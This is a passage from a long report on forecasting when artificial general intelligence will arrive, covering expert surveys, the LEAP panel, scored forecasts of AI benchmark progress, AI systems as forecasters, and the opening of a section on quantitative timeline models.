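So the groups do differ, although there are few predictions in each. The difference may not come from knowledge. Someone who expects AGI in twenty years has a much better reason to work on it than someone who expects it in a hundred, so people may enter the field because they are already optimistic, rather than become optimistic by working in it. The correction removes the evidence that experts have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive, but it is not evidence that they have such knowledge.

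Other reasons for doubt don't depend on the faulty column. Armstrong and Sotala often found fifty-year gaps between experts' dates. Another AI Impacts page, *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, observes that predictions spread over a century or so must mostly be wrong, though their average could still be informative. It adds that newer predictions are distributed much like all but the oldest ones, which is weak evidence that predictors weren't responding much to events.

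Psychologists who study expertise would expect experts to be poor at predicting when AGI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala summarise this research as showing that experts do well when they face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get that feedback every day, but someone who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2040 still doesn't know whether the prediction was right.

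### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Nobody can check the AGI forecasts yet, but older forecasts about other things may show how well people predict decades ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such evidence for Open Philanthropy and found surprisingly little he could use. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

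Some forecasts are precise enough to check. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was actually about 6.1 billion. But forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and few studies compared their forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend. Without that comparison, accurate forecasts might only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser also found that even the best-known forecasting exercises usually had no plan for checking the results, so the forecasters had little reason to care about being right.

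Existing studies give very different results. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communications.

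*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a better record. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020, some from a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

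Yet Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from what each team counted as a success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date. If a forecast made in 2000 said a technology would arrive in 2020, it had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so one that had arrived in 2003 still counted. Fye's team also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

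This matters a good deal for AI timelines, which are predictions about timing. Kott and Perconti's figure is also generous in other ways, because they dropped the forecasters' caveats, left out forecasts too vague to judge, and did not count important technologies the forecasters had failed to mention. They acknowledge that missing a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one.

The most careful study of long-range forecasting is about politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other forecasters to estimate probabilities 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Some questions were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and others were about which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after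 the last forecast period ended in 2022.

They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the average scores for forecasts 25 years ahead.

| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
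|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The same probability for every case, set at how often change really occurred | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "Nothing will change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Specialist knowledge can improve forecasts 25 years ahead in one subject but not in a related one. The specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to those that didn't. The specialists on borders were no more accurate than the other forecasters, though both groups beat the simple rules.

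Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had to answer quickly, in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all the answers were zero. Every successful prediction of a new nuclear power was about India, Pakistan or North Korea. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

The nuclear specialists were good at picking out the countries likely to build the bomb because they knew which ones had a weapons programme and a dangerous neighbour. The nearest equivalent in AI would be knowing which abilities will come before others. Predicting when AGI will arrive is a different task, and forecasters have no earlier AGIs to learn from, whereas the specialists in 1988 could study several countries that had already built the bomb.

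### Two questions, 69 years apart

Unlike published predictions, surveys can include people who would never have volunteered a date. The largest is the 2023 survey cited at the start of this report, whose medians of 2047 and 2116 showed how much definitions matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey went to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still considered it the most recent large survey of its kind.

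Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The "median" of 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's date.

One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

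| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| Even odds, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be about the same as the date for every task, or earlier. Instead it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

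The survey's researchers don't know why respondents gave later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, but they offer several possibilities. Before dating the automation of every occupation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made "every occupation" seem harder to automate than "every task". Respondents may also have thought of tasks as desk work and occupations as including physical work. Some may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing everyone. Finally, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

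The two sets of answers differ by a roughly constant factor. Counting from 2023, the 10% dates are 4 and 14 years away, and the even-odds dates are 24 and 93 years away. In both cases the longer wait is between three and a half and four times the shorter one. The respondents seem to have stretched the whole timeline by about that much when they thought about occupations, which added ten years to the 10% date and 69 years to the even-odds date.

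A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability that machines would have the ability by certain years, and the other half for the years by which they would give it certain probabilities. The two questions are logically equivalent, but for high-level machine intelligence, the group given fixed years reached even odds after 34 years and the group given fixed probabilities reached them after 17. This 17-year gap is larger than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues give as the usual effect of framing. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, and their result of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

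Grace and colleagues conclude from such effects that even the averaged answer to a particular question isn't an accurate guide. They note that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known special skill at forecasting. They still think AI researchers are among the best people to ask, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop.

### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

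Unlike the earlier surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) returns to the same people, with new questions about once a month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

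The institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is demanding, because a single occupation in which AI fell short would be enough to delay AGI, even if AI had transformed all the others. A footnote to the same report describes a somewhat different threshold, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so it isn't certain that everyone had the same threshold in mind.

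Unusually, the forecast counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. This avoids testing a system in every occupation, and it gives a definite answer even if AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Brockman put it. But panelists must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and they may not agree that AGI exists until years after it arrives. The institute plans to run LEAP only until 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2050.

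The median expert in LEAP gave an 80% chance that a majority will recognise AGI before 2100. The much-quoted median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, as do the 25% date of 2039 and the 75% date of 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50 divided by 80), about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the experts give even odds of AGI by the late 2050s. These calculations are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

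The "update" in the report's title concerns AI's expected impact, not the date of AGI. In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Nine months later, the experts' average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

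These comparisons are more reliable than most because the institute included only people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the rise. But the rise was small. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier rating, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one level.

### Counting votes as probabilities

LEAP's first wave also included a question about three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), raised two objections, and the second led to a correction.

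The first criticism was that the "slow" scenario described too much progress to be called slow. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write a short song as good as a record label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. There was no option for AI that had barely improved, and the critic argued that calling this progress "slow" would draw people's estimates upwards. One of LEAP's researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

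Both points are reasonable, but they don't rule out anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay near the first figure or description they see. To measure anchoring, the institute would have to give some panelists a different set of scenarios, as Grace and colleagues did with their two framings.

The second, simpler objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a share of votes, not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Two panelists with very different views of the future could both answer 23%. One might think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that everyone will agree about it if it happens, while the other might be certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid.

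By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its wording to report that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but much less informative than the original claim would have been. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this flaw because panelists had to give the probability that a majority would agree.

### Trusting the change more than the date

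Wording can move a survey's date by decades, but two surveys that use the same wording can still be compared, because a question that makes everybody's answers too late in one year probably does so in the other. Between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues' median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and their median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Although the two questions produced very different dates, the wait researchers expected fell by a little over a third on both, from 38 years to 24 for every task and from 142 to 93 for every occupation.

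Forecasts for nearer milestones also moved earlier, but by less. Of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had already found a similar shift on particular tasks. The 296 researchers it surveyed in 2019 gave even odds that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. But the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. It then moved much earlier within about a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

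Sarma and colleagues find the same shift towards earlier dates in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, and think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It does so only somewhat, because the forecasters are closely connected.

A shift in opinion is also hard to extrapolate. If the median date for every task had kept moving 13 years earlier with each annual survey, by 2025 it would have been 2021, which had already passed. More generally, researchers who can foresee that next year's evidence will bring their date forward ought to bring it forward now. If they use evidence well, future revisions should be about as likely to lengthen the expected wait as to shorten it. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they keep reacting too slowly, but one large jump is not enough to show that.

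Surveys also show how much experts disagree, if readers look at the individual answers. With 2,778 respondents, Grace and colleagues could estimate the average opinion more precisely than in 2022, but they warn that this doesn't mean the respondents agreed more. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. Only 10% of those asked said their view on this date differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

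If most researchers share an error, averaging their answers can't remove it, and asking ten times as many people the same question wouldn't reveal it. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave different answers when asked about tasks and about occupations, so anyone who wants a single date from it must first decide which answer to believe.

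## Forecasts that have been scored

Nobody can score the AGI dates in these surveys yet, but the dates for many forecasts of smaller steps in AI have passed. Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark produces a number on a known date, so there is little room to argue about who was right.

### Two early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters from the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two main benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of MATH. The median forecast was 12.7% for 2022 and 52% for 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised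 that the 2025 forecast was so high. The best system had already reached 50.3% by June 2022. On MMLU, the forecast for 2022 was 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%.

Steinhardt (2023) recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that both results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. One participant remembered that Hypermind had limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which would have made the tails too thin. But that limit doesn't explain why the middle of the MATH forecast was 38 points too low.

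Steinhardt had been surprised too, so in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June. AI scored 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did a little better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's reasoning, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

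The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, was much larger. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. They stopped updating at the end of October, a month before ChatGPT came out. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

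| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved. The experts were more wrong about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study, which would explain both results.

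Most participants in the tournament also did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't beat the rule either.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some later forecasters did well. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly early in their careers, answered a survey about AI in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

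| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
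| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because an OpenAI model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. The revenue forecast is more surprising. The survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure for annualised revenue (the current rate of income projected over a full year). But even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold. The forecast was too low by half, even though the respondents probably expected more from AI than almost anyone else.

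Other groups were further off. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AGI, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and made formal forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scores them alongside other people's. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panelists expected. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Oddly, the 421 survey respondents had forecast this benchmark more accurately eight months earlier, with less information.

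Some of that jump may come from corrections to the benchmark rather than progress in AI. A new version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. If every error had been in the official answer, an AI that solved everything would have scored only 58% on the old version. Forecasters in 2025 could not have allowed for these corrections, so the 94% is hard to compare with their forecasts.

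LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, gave a similar result. Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, and AI reached 53% a year before that date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 80%. Most forecasters expected a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI passed that in April. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October that forecast seemed on track.

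The errors were smaller for the use of AI at work. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. Todd may have overestimated revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion.

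Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This order matches the groups' earlier forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), where experts predicted much faster progress than the public and much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress.

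### The mathematics that came 28 years early

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. The question mentioned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

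People had moved their forecasts earlier in the meantime, but not by enough. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a related question to 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, with only weeks or months to go, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at 5%.

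A median forecast of 2054 still allows for a solution in 2026. If the researchers thought a solution was equally likely in every year, even odds by 2054 imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. On the same assumption, a 60% chance by 2040 implies about 6% within the first year. All these forecasts therefore gave the result roughly a one-in-twenty chance, so the result alone doesn't show that they were bad. They are much harder to defend given that AI solved hundreds of other problems within weeks.

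Todd says he was wrong because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new insight. This is Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight, and their example of an insight was the proof of a famous conjecture. In 2026 a great deal of grind on AI models produced insights of that kind, so the distinction misled forecasters who treated the two as separate.

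A few people expected this sort of progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt did better here than a thousand researchers, but one correct prediction from someone known for bold ones is weak evidence of skill.

### Predictions that came too early

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September 2025 it wasn't. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September. So the prediction came true a year late, at the company with perhaps the strongest reasons to use Claude. Amodei hadn't said he meant only Anthropic's code, and the share elsewhere is presumably lower.

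Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen months. Amodei's prediction just fits that range if he meant Anthropic's own code, since September 2026 was eighteen months after he made it, but it would still be wrong if he meant all the world's code.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. The misses were Amodei's prediction and the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance in 2022. But the ledger collects the most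 prominent predictions, and extreme predictions get more attention, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't show how often company leaders are normally right.

Progress so far has also been slower overall than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

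Most forecasters were right about the wider economy. They expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, confirms that there have been none. They deserve some credit, because people who foresaw the benchmark scores might easily have predicted mass unemployment too. But "no large change within two years" is usually a safe forecast for a national economy, and it would have been right in most years since 1945, whatever people knew about AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful as slowly as people with long timelines expect; revenue is the obvious exception to this pattern.

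### One surprise or many

Scott Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly". He writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, using methods that work well in other fields. Some experts think this needs no explanation, since even good forecasters are sometimes wrong.

The 2022 tournament shows how far that defence can go. The four AI results in the first table weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, which would be overwhelming evidence of a mistake. If they were linked as closely as possible, the chance was 2.3%, the same as for the least likely result alone. The experts' probabilities give 0.2% if the results were independent and 8.6% if they were linked as closely as possible.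 A sensible group could be surprised once by something it gave an 8.6% chance without having made a mistake.

The defence that forecasters were unlucky gets weaker each time they are surprised. Faster progress in language models could explain the results of both the Steinhardt contest and the tournament as a single piece of bad luck. It can't also explain errors in forecasts that people made in 2025, after they had seen those results. Todd says that AI began improving faster in 2024 and that he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. That was reasonable at the time, even though the faster trend continued and he was wrong.

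He also describes a simpler mistake. On a benchmark where AI starts from very low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both are a doubling. Someone who sees a rise from 2% to 4% and then expects 10% to become 12% will forecast too low for years, but people can learn to avoid this error of method. The doubling has to stop near the top of the scale, since a score of 60% can't double.

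### Correcting for the error

Forecasts that are always wrong by about the same amount in the same direction can be corrected. A cook whose kitchen scale always reads 100 grams too light can add 100 grams, but no fixed correction will help if the readings range from 500 grams too light to 500 grams too heavy. AI forecasts have both kinds of error, and the 2025 survey can show roughly how large each is.

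On the four benchmarks in that survey with percentage scores, the median forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. Adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have reduced the typical error (the root mean square) only from about 12 points to about 10.5. The forecast for Cybench would still have been 13 points too low, and the one for SWE-bench, already too high, would have been nearly 14 points too high. Four benchmarks are far too few to be conclusive, and this group was less biased than most. A superforecaster from 2022 would have gained much more from the same correction. Still, knowing the direction of the error is less useful when its size varies so much. The researchers who said 2054 expected to wait 29 years and waited less than two, whereas the forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right.

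There is some evidence that people can correct themselves. Steinhardt was surprised in 2022 but well calibrated in 2023, though on only two benchmarks. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025. But the tournament's superforecasters were too cautious about AI again, even though they knew they had been too cautious before and a participant had quoted Steinhardt's results as a warning.

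Any correction also assumes that whatever caused the old errors will continue. Suppose some ability has been doubling every six months while forecasters assume it doubles every twelve. Over two years, they predict a fourfold increase and get a sixteenfold one. Someone who corrects for this error then predicts a sixteenfold increase over the next two years. If growth slows to one doubling a year, the corrected forecast will be too high by a factor of four, the same factor by which the earlier forecast was too low.

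Correcting the error means assuming the trend will last, but leaving it uncorrected means assuming it will slow, which has repeatedly proved wrong since 2021. History gives some reason for caution, because the error has changed direction at least once within the span of a single career. Simon and Minsky's forecasts in the 1960s were far too early, but anyone who responded by adding a few decades to every AI forecast would have done terribly in the 2020s. The experts Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 were in between. According to Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*, their dates for 32 milestones looked about right at first sight.

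The safest correction is probably for forecasters to plot progress on a logarithmic scale, start from the trend, and depart from it only when they have a reason. That would have fixed much of what went wrong in 2022 and 2025 without adding an arbitrary amount to the forecasts. It would not help them predict the year the trend ends, so they should also widen the distribution on the slow side as well as moving its middle earlier.

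### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might also make the forecasts. ForecastBench gives people and AI systems the same yes-or-no questions about future events, and people did better at first. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.136 for the best AI models, or 0.122 when the models could see the crowd's forecast. By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The differences between the best systems and the superforecasters were small enough to be due to chance.

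Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. *FutureEval spring results* reports that a team of ten professionals still beat the best bots on 99 shared questions in a Metaculus contest in spring 2026.

Some of the AI systems' apparent skill may come from copying market prices. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of more than 400,000 forecasts on ForecastBench, finds that none of 527 entries beat the market prices that the systems had been shown. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies a good market will score well, but it can't help with a question that has no market or one where the market is wrong.

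AI forecasters are likely to make the same errors as people about the date of AGI. The AI forecasters that matched the best human forecasters on other questions also gave the same 5% chance that a Millennium Problem would be solved in 2026. They presumably learned to forecast from a written record in which people underestimate AI, and they start from much the same base rates as people do.

Alexander is more hopeful about using them for policy, since an AI can answer hundreds of conditional questions cheaply. But about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he spoke to think they are still behind top superforecasters. Conditional questions can also mislead. If a forecaster expects faster AI progress in worlds where Congress restricts data centres, the reason may be that alarming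 progress leads Congress to act, and the restriction itself could still slow AI down.

The institute tests whether AI systems can separate cause from coincidence by having them forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what the decision caused, which nobody can do with a real decision by Congress.

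### From next year's benchmark to AGI

Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, and would weight each person's longer-range forecasts by their accuracy in these tournaments. This would produce better records than anyone has now, but the evidence so far on whether short-range skill carries over to AGI forecasts is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Among the 421 respondents to the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

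Groups with good records can also disagree widely. In October 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In January 2023 Samotsvety, another group of accomplished forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, lists both figures. Samotsvety's definition differed in requiring AGI to pass a demanding conversation test, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a factor of 31. The figure among the tournament's AI experts was 9%, but only five of them answered.

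Track records favour cautious forecasters, whether or not they have more insight. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), by a member of Samotsvety, points out that predicting "no change" works well until something changes. Suppose one person gives AGI no chance in any year and another gives it 10% every year. In each year without AGI, the first scores a perfect 0 and the second 0.01, so after ten such years the first looks like the better forecaster. If AGI arrives in the eleventh year, the first scores 1 and the second 0.81, which gives the second the better total, 0.91 against 1. By then it is too late for the record to help anyone decide whom to believe about AGI. The essay also suggests that forecasters may have picked up their habits during decades of fairly slow technological change.

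The scored questions also differ from questions about AGI timelines. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and that those that have resolved are mostly the shortest ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to find fault, but it is right about this. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over decades, for an event whose definition people still dispute. Even clear questions can become obsolete within a year. The 2025 survey included a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, and OpenAI dropped the category that April.

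Politics may also affect the arrival date more than it used to. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people who predicted AI's abilities well did so largely by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs. Their record on politics, geopolitics and culture is much worse, and there is no similar graph for predicting whether governments will agree to a pause in AI development.

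In one respect, AGI could be easier to forecast than ordinary events. A football match depends partly on luck that no amount of knowledge removes. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that AGI may involve very little such luck, because someone who understood intelligence well enough could tell whether AGI was within easy reach. If so, today's forecasts are spread so widely mostly because forecasters don't know enough about AI, and the spread could narrow a lot as people learn more. Superforecasters' skill at weighing news and base rates doesn't give them that knowledge.

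## Quantitative models of the arrival date

To build a timeline model, a forecaster chooses something measurable, estimates how fast it is growing, and guesses what level it will have reached when the milestone arrives. The simplest example uses money. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold each year. Suppose AGI has arrived once AI earns $100 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole world economy. Then:

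wait = ln(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln(5,000) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 6 years

Counting from late 2025, that gives the end of 2031. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to $10 trillion, would move the date only 1.6 years earlier. But if revenue only doubled each year, the wait would be about twelve years. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore shift the date more than a huge error in the threshold.

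The AI Futures Project admits that this method is somewhat silly, because every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off. Revenue is also only a rough sign of what AI can do. Most modellers have preferred to extrapolate computing power or AI's performance on tasks.

### Biological Anchors

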